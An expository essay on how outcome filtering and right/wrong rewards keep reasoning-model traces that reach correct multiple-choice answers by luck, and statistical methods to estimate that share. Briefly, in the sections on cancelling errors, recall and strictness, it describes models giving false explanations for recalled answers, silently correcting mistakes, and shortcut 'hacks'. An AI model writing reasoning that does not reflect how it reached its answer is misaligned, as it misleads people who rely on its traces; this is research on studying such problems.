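# Estimating how many outcome-filtered reasoning traces are right by luck

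## Why checking only the answer keeps some traces that are right by luck

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before its answer, and the two together make up a trace. Training such a model takes a great many traces. People who can write good ones are slow and expensive, so much of the training material comes from models themselves. A model attempts questions with known answers, and the developer keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. This procedure, called outcome filtering or rejection sampling, takes little labor because nobody has to read the working.

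On multiple-choice questions, checking only the answer keeps some traces that are right by luck. A model that can't work out the answer still picks a letter, and with four options a random pick is right one time in four. When the pick is right, the trace behind it enters the training set beside traces that solved the question. This is a lucky trace, and the lucky share is the fraction of kept traces that are lucky. Estimating that share is hard, partly because chance is only one of several ways to reach a right answer without good working.

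### The filter, step by step

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*. For each question, a model samples K traces. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the key, and the developer keeps the traces that match and discards the rest. The developer then fine-tunes a model, which means training it further to reproduce the kept traces token by token. The improved model can generate the next batch of traces for another round. In their experiments, Deng and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and dropped every question that produced no right answer.

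Dropping those questions probably filters out material that is too hard for the model when the questions are mathematics problems like the ones in that study, but it does very little for multiple choice. Sixteen blind guesses among five options include about three right answers on average, and at least one about 97% of the time, so a question the model does not understand at all will usually still contribute a few traces.

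*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's first widely copied reasoning model. DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which made the data more readable but didn't test whether the reasoning was valid. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B used much the same method, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) proposes a better way to sample traces but still accepts them based on their final answers, noting that this "does not establish the validity of every intermediate reasoning step".

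Reinforcement learning with a right/wrong reward applies the same test during training, rather than to build a file of kept traces. Each trace gets a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded traces more probable. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question and based the accuracy reward on the final answer alone. Its reinforcement-learning data included about 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

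DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), reinforces a right answer more strongly when fewer traces for the same question are right. It scores each trace by subtracting the group's average reward from the trace's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction p of the group is right, each right trace scores √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when eight of sixteen are right and about 3.9 when only one is. A lone right answer therefore gets the strongest reinforcement, and on a multiple-choice question it is also the one we should most suspect of being lucky. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, sampled 32 traces per question from two small Llama models on five-option mathematics questions. When few of the 32 answers were right, there was rarely even one trace whose working a judge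 model accepted.

### How the STaR paper stated the problem

This problem has been known since the early days of the method. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning traces. They put ten worked examples in the prompt, generated a trace for every training question, kept the traces with the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process until performance stopped rising. They stated that this filter relies on the assumption that traces leading to right answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. They also showed that the process approximates reinforcement learning with a right/wrong reward, because failed traces get a reward of zero and so add nothing to the gradient.

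The assumption is safer for some tasks than for others. In the addition problems, faulty working almost always produced a wrong total. But CommonsenseQA asks everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, so about 20% of answers would be right by chance, however poor the reasoning. Simple cues, such as similarity of meaning between the question and an option, raise this to about 30%. GPT-J, which produced the traces that started the loop, scored 36.6% with ten worked examples and no training, only a few points better than using such cues.

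Some of the printed traces are obviously bad. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the task is to name what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The reasoning in the trace is that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but irrelevant, and its conclusion is the correct answer, "tree".

The loop still raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%. In a small blind comparison on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later reasoning above the earlier. The reasoning improved despite the bad traces, but the comparison cannot show how much better it would have become without them.

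Zelikman and colleagues found that right answers with wrong reasoning became substantially more common when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it is an obvious way to collect more right answers to hard questions, but the models trained on samples taken at 0.5 and 0.7 were worse than those trained at their usual low setting. On addition, the written working gradually became nonsense and learning stalled. Later work still used high temperatures, with Deng and colleagues sampling at 0.7 and DeepSeek at 1. Those models are far stronger than GPT-J, so the effect may be weaker for them. The concern remains, however. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that human experts rejected a larger proportion of accepted answers when questions had needed more attempts.

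The 2022 paper closes with this limitation: tasks with a high level of chance success, such as yes/no decisions, yield many poor traces, and filtering out bad reasoning in such settings is "an open problem".

### Four combinations, of which two pass

A trace's reasoning can be sound or unsound whether its answer is right or wrong. From here on, an unsound trace is a kept trace whose written reasoning does not support its right answer; many papers call this a false positive. The unsound share is the fraction of kept traces that are unsound. Schumann and Riezler report the complement, process accuracy, the fraction of right-answer traces whose reasoning a judge accepts.

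In a made-up example of 100 traces on four-option questions, 40 have sound working, and 95% of those end on the right letter. The other 60 have unsound working, and 25% of those end on the right letter.

| | Answer matches the key | Answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound working | 38 kept | 2 discarded |
| Unsound working | 15 kept | 45 discarded |

The filter keeps all 53 traces in the left-hand column, and 15 of them (28%) are unsound. If the questions had two options instead of four, unsound traces would reach the correct answer half the time and make up 44% of the kept traces. If the questions required a typed answer that unsound traces got right one time in fifty, the share would be about 3%. The model's reasoning is the same in all three cases, and only the number of answers an unsound trace could reach differs. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), where each answer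 is an entire grid of cells, a read-through of 1,144 kept traces led to the removal of only 16, which is consistent with this explanation.

Traces in the top right cell, which have sound working but a wrong answer, are not always the model's fault. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, attribute them mostly to formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, but a wrong answer key can also produce them. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked closely at 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective in 16. Filtering with a faulty key discards good traces and can keep bad ones. Guo and colleagues call the bottom left cell "spurious rewards".

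Filtering by answer can still raise the share of sound traces, which is a good argument that the lucky ones should not matter much. In the invented example, filtering cut the share of unsound traces from 60% to 28%. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the probability of a right answer given sound working, β the probability given unsound working, and q the fraction of traces with sound working. If α is greater than β and the group of samples is large, the average score of a sound trace is proportional to (1 − q)(α − β), which is positive, and that of an unsound trace to −q(α − β), which is negative. Training then favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning.

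The theorem is about averages, and it is weakest where lucky traces are most common. The effect depends entirely on the gap α − β, which a short list of answer options narrows by raising β. When the model cannot solve a question, q is zero, so there is no sound trace to favour and every rewarded trace is unsound. Even when q is well above zero, an unsound trace with the right answer is reinforced as much as a sound one in its group. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds an empirical doubt. Models can solve many of its test tasks without written reasoning, so training can raise accuracy while doing little to shape that reasoning.

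### Ways of being right without an argument

In an invented multiple-choice question, a shop raises the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and later takes 20% off the new price. What does the coat cost now: (A) 76, (B) 80, (C) 84 or (D) 100 euros? The price goes from 80 to 100 and back to 80, so the correct answer is B. At least four kinds of trace could reach B without showing this calculation.

The simplest kind of lucky trace is a blind guess. The model writes a few sentences about how shops use discounts, calculates nothing and answers B. If sampled again, it might just as easily answer C. A blind guess among four options has a one in four chance of being right, and guessing formulas from educational testing start from this probability.

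In an informed guess, the model rules out 100 as too high because the price went up and then down, and picks 80 because that number appears in the question. The answer can still be right by chance, but the probability is no longer one in four. Guo and colleagues write the probability of a right answer under flawed reasoning as (1 − λ)s + λ/n, where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the model's systematic preference for the right option over the distractors (the wrong options). Weak distractors raise s, while well-made ones that match a common misconception lower it, possibly below 1/n, in which case flawed reasoning does worse than blind guessing. Elimination can also be sound reasoning. A trace that rules out A, C and D on good grounds has proved B, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists the elimination of explicit answer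 choices among legitimate techniques.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose the model takes 25% of 80 to be 16 and arrives at 96, then calculates the discount on the original 80 instead of the new price, gets 16 again, and subtracts it to reach 80, the correct answer. Something similar happens in real traces. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question about how many of a set of computed values lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two that mattered were different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both were under 14, so the count was correct. In another case, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is fitted to the bridge. It reasoned about the amplitude instead, found that it falls, and answered "down", which was correct because the frequency also falls.

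In recall, unlike the other cases, the model saw the coat question and its answer during training and produces B from memory. It then adds the false explanation that a rise followed by a fall always brings a price back to where it began. A 25% rise and a 25% fall would leave the coat at 75 euros, but the model's answer didn't depend on the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which a model makes a mistake in its trace and later corrects it without saying so before reaching the right answer. The only cases it found involved questions that had probably been in the training data. Ren and colleagues also describe models that propose an answer, often from memory, and check only that it fits the given conditions, without ruling out other answers. This accounted for 60% of the shortcuts they identified in chemistry.

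### Lucky and unsound are different properties

All four coat traces are unsound, but not all are right by luck. The blind guess is lucky, and so is the trace with cancelling errors, although the chance that arithmetic errors cancel has no fixed value such as one in four. How lucky the informed guess is depends on how much the model had really ruled out. The recalled answer involves no luck, because the model would answer B every time, always with a bad explanation. The answers that GPT-J was given in STaR were not guesses either, whatever the quality of its reasoning. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the right answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and then deleted the hint from the training example. About 8.5% of the training questions entered the final round in this way.

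The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model might pick B by chance and then write a valid calculation for it, since a true conclusion is easier to argue for once the model has it in view. The trace would then be sound even though the answer was a guess. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the text looks the same as a solution the model actually worked out. Lucky traces are therefore not simply a subset of unsound ones, and a count of bad arguments can overestimate or underestimate the number of guesses.

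The share of traces judged unsound also depends on how strict the reader is. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 traces with a right answer and at least one false step. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip that didn't affect the requested result. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. Ren and colleagues use a different standard. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the matching product proves the answer, so by the definition used here the trace is sound and not right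 by luck.

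## Theory: estimating luck from repeated answers to one question

Reading traces is slow, and readers disagree about which ones are unsound. Counting answers takes much less work. A developer who samples many traces per question already knows how often the model was right on each question, and can use that rate, with an assumption about guessing, to estimate the share of correct traces that are right by luck. The assumption comes from educational testing, where it is about a century old and has had critics for most of that time.

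### The knowledge-or-guess model

Suppose a question has m options and the model does one of two things on each attempt. In a fraction k of attempts it works out the answer and is right. In the rest it picks blindly among all the options and is right one time in m. Its success rate is then

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and the second term is the rate of lucky answers. The developer can observe p but not k. Solving for k gives k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1), and putting this back into the second term gives a lucky rate of (1 − p)/(m − 1). Dividing by p, the rate of right answers of any kind, gives

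lucky share = (1 − p) / ((m − 1)p)

In this model, every wrong answer is a blind guess. Blind guesses fall evenly across the options, so the right option receives about as many of them as each distractor does. With four options and a success rate of 0.4, a hundred attempts produce 60 wrong answers, or about 20 per distractor, so about 20 of the 40 right answers were blind guesses too. The lucky share is therefore 50%, and the language model works out the answer in only 20% of attempts (k = 0.2), even though its accuracy is well above the 25% that guessing alone would give. The lucky share falls to 14% at a success rate of 0.7 and under 4% at 0.9.

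Examiners use the same reasoning to mark tests. They score R right and W wrong answers as R − W/(m − 1), which subtracts the estimated number of lucky answers. For true/false questions this is rights minus wrongs, a rule that first appeared in print in 1920, according to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of a student who answers 25 of 50 five-option questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The 12 wrong answers imply 15 blind guesses, three of them right, so the score is 22 and the student's lucky share is 3 out of 25, or 12%. Frary thinks "correction for guessing" is a bad name for the formula because the result is not a reasonable estimate of what the student would have scored without guessing.

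*Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to simulate medical exams with five options per question. When everyone answered every question and the pass mark moved to match the scoring rule, the same people passed with and without the correction, because the corrected score is then a linear function of the uncorrected one and cannot change anyone's rank. Similarly, the formula estimates how many kept traces are lucky, but it does not identify which ones.

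### Sampling more often can let in more luck

The formula describes all the right answers a model gives. The lucky share of a training set also depends on which of those answers the developer keeps.

If a model works out half the questions in a set on every attempt and guesses blindly among five options on the other half, its average success rate is 0.6. A developer who keeps every right trace gets a lucky share of about 17%, however many times the model attempts each question, and the formula gives the same figure from the average rate alone. The developer might instead keep one right trace per question, as Schumann and Riezler did when they built fine-tuning sets to compare questions of different difficulty. This stops easy questions from dominating the data. Each question the model works out then supplies one trace, and each question it guesses on supplies one if at least one of N guesses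 is right, which has probability 1 − (4/5)^N.

| Attempts per question | Unsolved questions that supply a trace | Lucky share when keeping one trace per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 59% | 37% |
| 8 | 83% | 45% |
| 16 | 97% | 49% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 50% |

With 32 attempts per question, almost every question the model cannot solve contributes a trace, and half of the traces in the training set are right by luck, even though the model is no worse than it was with one attempt.

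The same arithmetic can distort a common evaluation measure, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in a given number of attempts. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a method for improving a model's reasoning, leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of this measure because many guesses among a few options would inflate it.

*Mining or Synthesis?* contains a theorem about this kind of selection. Let α be the probability that a trace is correct, and ε the probability that an incorrect one passes the checker. If the checker never rejects a correct trace, the pass rate is α + (1 − α)ε, which is the knowledge-or-guess equation with ε in place of 1/m. The false share of passing traces is (1 − α)ε divided by the pass rate. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so extra attempts don't raise it on average for a given question, but they do change which questions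 enter the data. A question that the model passes half the time enters with almost any number of attempts. One that it passes once in sixteen attempts usually enters only when the model makes many attempts, and its single pass is more likely to be false.

To prove this, *Mining or Synthesis?* assumes that ε is the same for every question and that every value of α between 0 and 1 is equally likely before sampling. If exactly one of N attempts passes, the expected false share then rises strictly with N, because each additional failure shifts the probability distribution of α downward, and the false share is larger when α is smaller. For blind guessing, ε is 1/m and the expected false share is N/(N + m). With four options, a lone right answer has a 33% chance of being lucky if there were two attempts, 67% if there were eight and 89% if there were 32.

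These percentages apply to questions with a single right answer, so they overstate the lucky share of a training set that also includes questions the model usually gets right. They also depend on the assumed spread of α. If all values are equally likely, the model solves half of the questions more often than not. That is optimistic for a hard benchmark, where the real risk is probably higher. Assuming the same ε for every question is reasonable for blind guesses among a fixed number of options, but less so when some questions have much more tempting distractors than others. The direction of the effect seems secure because it agrees with the paper's human review.

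The paper also gives a cruder version, which uses only the most likely value of α instead of the full distribution. With four options, this version implies that a single right answer in four attempts is certainly right by luck, because blind guessing would average one in four. But a model that works out the answer a tenth of the time could easily get the same result. Averaging over the possible values of α gives a 50% chance that the answer was right by luck, which is a more sensible estimate from so little data.

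### Solvability

Schumann and Riezler handle any number of right answers, not just one. They define solvability as the probability that the model's true success rate on a question is above chance. Suppose that c of N answers are right. Before seeing them, assume that every success rate μ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of the observed count is proportional to μ^c (1 − μ)^(N − c), so after sampling, μ follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + N − c. Solvability is the part of this distribution that lies above 1/m:

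solvability = P(μ > 1/m), where μ ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + N − c)

This equals the probability that N + 1 blind guesses would give at most c right answers, so it is easy to calculate. With five options and 32 attempts, a blind guesser would get about six right. The table compares solvability with the lucky share under the knowledge-or-guess model, assuming the observed rate of right answers is the true rate.

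| Right answers out of 32, five options | Solvability | Estimated lucky share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 100% (capped) |
| 6 | 50% | 100% (capped) |
| 8 | 80% | 75% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 42% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 25% |

With twelve right answers the question is almost certainly solvable, yet by the formula five of the twelve are due to luck. Solvability measures how confident the developer can be that the success rate is above a threshold, so one minus solvability is not the share of right answers that are lucky.

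The difference becomes clearer with more data. Take a question with four options and a true success rate of 0.30. It counts as solvable because the rate is above 0.25, but k is only about 0.07, and 78% of the right answers are lucky. Ten right answers out of 32 would give a solvability of 82%, and 96 out of 320 would give about 98%. More attempts push solvability towards 100%, but the lucky share stays at 78%.

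Schumann and Riezler found that, on the five-option mathematics questions described earlier, solvability closely followed the fraction of questions for which at least one of 32 traces had working that a judge model accepted. Solvability is therefore good evidence of whether the model can ever solve a question, and a plausible weight for training, which is how they went on to use it. It does not measure what proportion of the traces with right answers are sound.

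The estimates for individual questions are also noisy. With 12 right answers out of 32, a margin of two standard errors puts the true success rate between about 0.20 and 0.55, and the lucky share between 21% and 98%. Pooling a hundred questions with the same success rate would narrow the range for the lucky share to between 39% and 45%. It is especially hard to tell which side of a threshold a rate falls on when the rate is close to it. In Pink and colleagues' simulated exams, the pass mark corresponded to k = 0.5, and an examinee with k = 0.45 still passed 9% of the time on 300 questions.

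The first row of the table shows a different problem, a score below chance. A blind guesser would get two or fewer right out of 32 only about 3% of the time, which suggests that something is drawing the model to a wrong answer. The uniform prior allows for success rates below chance, but the knowledge-or-guess model does not, and the uncapped formula would give an impossible lucky share of 375%.

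### What the counts cannot identify

The calculations so far assume that a model without the answer is right exactly one time in m. Now let this guess rate be any value g. The success rate becomes p = k + (1 − k)g, and the lucky share becomes g(1 − p)/((1 − g)p). We observe p, but k and g are both unknown. If a model is right 40% of the time, the lucky share is 50% when g is 1/4, 75% when g is 1/3 and 100% when g is 0.4. If the distractors are tempting enough to lower g to 0.15, the share is 26%. A million attempts would determine p to about three decimal places, but all of these shares would still be possible.

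Partial knowledge is the best-known reason for g to exceed 1/m. Frary describes a student who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average, the student gets five right and ten wrong. The usual formula therefore counts 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7, answers as known, although the student knew none. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". More than twenty years earlier, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* had listed partial knowledge, eliminating options and habitually choosing options in certain positions among the factors that weaken the model.

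Language models have some of the same habits. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models scored above random guessing when given the answer options without the question. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the same effect and raises the question of whether random guessing is an appropriate baseline for these models.

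In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from choosing among only a few options. They took groups of questions about the same passage, combined all their options into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. For five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries. A model that recognizes the right answer should still find it, but one that was choosing the least implausible of four options may now pick a different entry. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 0.03, while the two weakest, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-7B, each lost 0.24.

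These results allow a rough check of the lucky-share formula. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.4% with four options, which implies that it answered 61% of the questions without guessing and that 14% of its right answers were lucky. It scored 46.7% with the combined list, which implies that it answered only 44% without guessing, assuming blind guesses among 20 options. If 44% is closer to the truth, about 38% of its right answers in the four-option format came some other way, and it got about 47% of the remaining questions right instead of the 25% expected from blind guessing. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two estimates of the share of right answers that were lucky are 2% and 4%, so the formula makes little difference for a model that can answer nearly every question without guessing.

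The higher figures probably include some answers that were not lucky, because eliminating options can be sound reasoning. The drop in scores on the longer list seems to have come from the plausible alternatives rather than the list's length. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the distractors with correct answers to unrelated questions, keeping the list just as long, every text model scored at least as well as it had with four options. The models in this experiment answered without extended reasoning, so models that write out long traces could have smaller elimination credits.

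A model that doesn't know the answer may also choose the same option on all 32 attempts because of its position or wording. If that option is right, the observed success rate is 1 and the estimated lucky share is zero. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, considered how likely a guesser is to be right on every repeat. At a guess rate of 0.25, ten right answers in a row would happen about once in a million tries. At a guess rate of 0.9, they would happen 35% of the time. A perfect record therefore rules out blind guessing but not reliance on a strong surface cue. Cavalin and colleagues vary the options between repeats to make such cues less reliable.

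Other errors make the formula overestimate luck. It counts every wrong answer as a failed guess, but *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* points out that people also make mistakes when copying answers they know onto the answer sheet. A reasoning model can similarly reach the right answer and then print the wrong letter. With four options, every three such slips raise the estimated number of lucky answers by one.

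A tempting distractor causes a larger error, but the developer can often detect it by looking at which wrong answers the model chose. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, give the example of 20 students answering a five-option question, with four right and 16 wrong. In one version, all 16 choose the same distractor. In another, they divide evenly among the four distractors. The lucky-share formula counts all four right answers as lucky in both versions. That is believable when the wrong answers are evenly spread. But if nobody chose three of the distractors, it is unlikely that many students were guessing blindly, since blind guesses should have landed on those options too.

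Diener and colleagues measure this spread with Shannon entropy, the sum of −q log₂ q over the distractors, where q is the fraction of all students who chose each one. It is 1.86 bits for the even division and 0.26 bits when everyone who is wrong agrees. They tested the measure on a standard set of mechanics questions. On the questions with the most concentrated wrong answers, most of the students who were wrong had picked the option that matched a misconception known from interviews. High entropy is harder to interpret because it could come from guessing or from a group that makes several different mistakes.

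The same idea gives a rough upper limit on blind luck in a model's repeated answers. If blind guesses are spread evenly across the options, the right option should receive no more of them than the total number of answers the least popular distractor received, apart from sampling noise. Suppose a model answers a five-option question 32 times, choosing the right option eight times and the distractors 20, 2, 1 and 1 times. The formula divides the 24 wrong answers by four and estimates six lucky answers, while the count for the least popular distractor gives a limit of about one. The other seven right answers could still be lucky in a different sense if the model narrowed the choice to two options and guessed between them, but answer counts can't show whether it did.

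### Separating solved questions from guessed ones

Repeated answers to one question determine only its success rate, but repeating many questions gives more information because the number of right answers varies between them. Suppose the model can solve a fraction θ of the questions, with success rate a, and guesses on the others, with success rate g. The number of right answers in N attempts at a question then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions. If a and g are far enough apart, a histogram of these counts has two humps, one near gN and one near aN. By fitting this mixture, the developer could estimate g instead of assuming that it is 1/m.

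Two attempts per question are not enough to estimate the lucky share of correct answers, even with unlimited questions. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.75 and half have 0.25. The model will be right twice on 31.25% of the questions, once on 37.5% and never on 31.25%. The percentages are the same if 20% of the questions have a success rate of 1 and the other 80% have 0.375. But if the model is guessing on the questions with the lower rate, the lucky share is 25% in the first case and 60% in the second. A third attempt would distinguish the two cases, because the model would be right all three times on 21.9% of the questions in the first and 24.2% in the second.

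*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) also uses two attempts as its example of a mixture that the data cannot determine, and contrasts it with five attempts. Two groups have three unknowns, θ, a and g, while N attempts provide N independent proportions, so N must be at least three. For r groups, N must be at least 2r − 1, which Blischke showed in 1964 to be necessary and sufficient, according to *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015). These proportions do not identify which group is guessing. The natural choice is the group with the lower success rate, but that could be wrong if the model has a consistent misconception about some questions and is lucky on others.

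Stronger assumptions reduce the number of attempts needed. If g is known to be 1/m, two attempts are enough to estimate the other two quantities. If we also assume that the model is always right on the questions it can solve, one attempt is enough, and the examiners' formula R − W/(m − 1) gives the estimate.

Real questions are unlikely to fall into two groups, each with a single success rate. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show how much this can matter in a closely related problem. They asked seven open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times for each item under three prompts, and collected 52,500 judgments. A correct answer corresponds to a solvable question, and the rate at which a judge accepts incorrect answers corresponds to g. They fitted a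 mixture of two binomials without human labels, then compared the results with those labels.

The mixture's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate missed the value calculated from the human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The mixture also underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42. The judges tended to repeat their verdicts, accepting some incorrect answers almost every time and rejecting others almost every time. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten judgments of an item contained no more information than one or two independent ones. The mixture treated this consistency as accuracy. A developer who fitted it to multiple-choice answers could similarly count consistent guesses that happened to be right as knowledge, and so underestimate the lucky share.

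Zhang and Martinez improved the fit by letting success rates vary within each group, which adds one more unknown. They prove that this model needs at least four attempts, that four are not always sufficient, and that five are enough for almost all parameter values. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value about 90% of the time, but their average width was about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations with very consistent judges, even this model underestimated the error rates, and increasing the attempts from five to twenty helped little. Although judging an answer is a different task from choosing one, and long reasoning traces may vary more than short verdicts, these results are a good reason to distrust a narrow interval from a simple mixture.

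The fits worked best when the judges accepted correct answers much more often than incorrect ones. When the difference was below 0.2, the fitted model did no better than chance at telling correct items from incorrect ones. Revealing the human labels for a tenth of the items reduced the average error in the estimate of how many were correct from 0.122 to 0.027 in the settings where judges favored correct answers at all. It did not improve the classification of the remaining items. For lucky traces, the labels would have to record whether the model had worked out the answer, and the answer key does not contain that information.

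## Theory: item response models fitted across many questions and models

Repeated answers to one question can be used to estimate its success rate but not its guess rate. Answers from other models can help with the guess rate. If the weakest models, which cannot solve a question, still get it right 40% of the time, a guess rate of 1/m is probably too low for that question. Item response theory, the statistical framework behind exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, makes this comparison across many questions and answerers at once. It assigns each answerer an ability and each question a curve that gives the probability of a right answer at every level of ability.

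### From one parameter to three

In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, success depends only on the gap between the answerer's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

An answerer whose ability equals a question's difficulty is right half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. Because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and researchers usually place it at the average ability.

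The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability θ and difficulty b by a discrimination parameter a, so that P = σ(a(θ − b)). When a = 2, a gap of +1 gives a success rate of 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 12%. When a is near zero, strong and weak answerers do about equally well on the question.

Both curves approach zero as ability falls, a limitation noted in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026). Someone who knows nothing about a four-option question should still be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model, which Birnbaum published in 1968, therefore adds a floor, the guessing parameter c:

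P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines c as the probability that a person correctly answers a question that is much too difficult for them. With this parameter, the success rate at θ = b is halfway between c and 1.

### The probability that a right answer was a guess

Suppose an answerer works out the answer with probability σ (short for σ(a(θ − b))), and otherwise guesses and is right with probability c. The success rate is σ + (1 − σ)c, which rearranges to the three-parameter curve. The second term is the rate of lucky answers, so the probability that a right answer was a guess is

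c(1 − σ)/P

If c is 0.2 and σ is 0.3, then P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Out of 100 attempts, the answerer solves 30 and guesses on 70, and 14 of the guesses are right. The lucky share is 14 out of 44, or 32%. For a stronger answerer with σ = 0.9 on the same question, the lucky share is 2%.

The formula has the same form as the one for the knowledge-or-guess model, with σ replacing k and c replacing the fixed guess rate. Unlike that rate, c can vary from question to question, and the answers of weak models provide evidence about it.

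### Why this reading is contested

The calculation assumes that the answerer guesses only after trying and failing to solve the question. Suppose instead that the answerer looks for a surface cue first. With probability c the cue leads to the right option, and otherwise the answerer tries to solve the question and succeeds with probability σ. The success rate is again c + (1 − c)σ, so right and wrong answers alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. But the share of right answers that came from the cue is now c/P, which is 45% in the example instead of 32%. The difference comes from the 6 attempts in 100 where the cue worked but the answerer could also have solved the question. Those 6 traces matter for training data because a model that takes a shortcut may never write out the working it was capable of.

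Ability, difficulty and guessing can also be traded against one another. Maris and Bechger showed in 2009 that when all questions have the same discrimination, very different values of the other parameters predict exactly the same success rates. To see why, set a = 1 and write A for e^θ and B for e^b. The three-parameter curve becomes

P = (A + cB)/(A + B)

If we add a constant t to every answerer's A, subtract t from every question's B, and change each guessing parameter c to (cB − t)/(B − t), the numerator and denominator stay the same, so every predicted success rate does too. The table applies this to the example above, where A is 3 and B is 7.

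| t | A | B | c | Success rate | Solved without guessing | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 | 44% | 20% | 55% |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.20 | 44% | 30% | 32% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.07 | 44% | 40% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0 | 44% | 44% | 0% |

The values of t are limited because neither A nor c can be negative. t can't be negative if some answerer can't solve any question (A = 0), and it can't be positive if there is a question nobody can get right by guessing (c = 0). Without such cases, fitting software still returns a single answer because it assumes something about the distribution of abilities or the likely values of c. The estimated lucky share depends partly on those assumptions.

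Letting discrimination vary breaks this exact tie, but near ties remain. At every ability from zero upwards, a curve with c = 0.2, a = 1.5 and b = 0 differs by less than one percentage point from a curve with c = 0 (no guessing), a = 1.43 and b = −0.26. Yet at zero ability, 17% of right answers are lucky under the first curve and none are under the second. The curves differ substantially only for weak answerers, with predicted success rates of 24% and 8% at an ability of −2.

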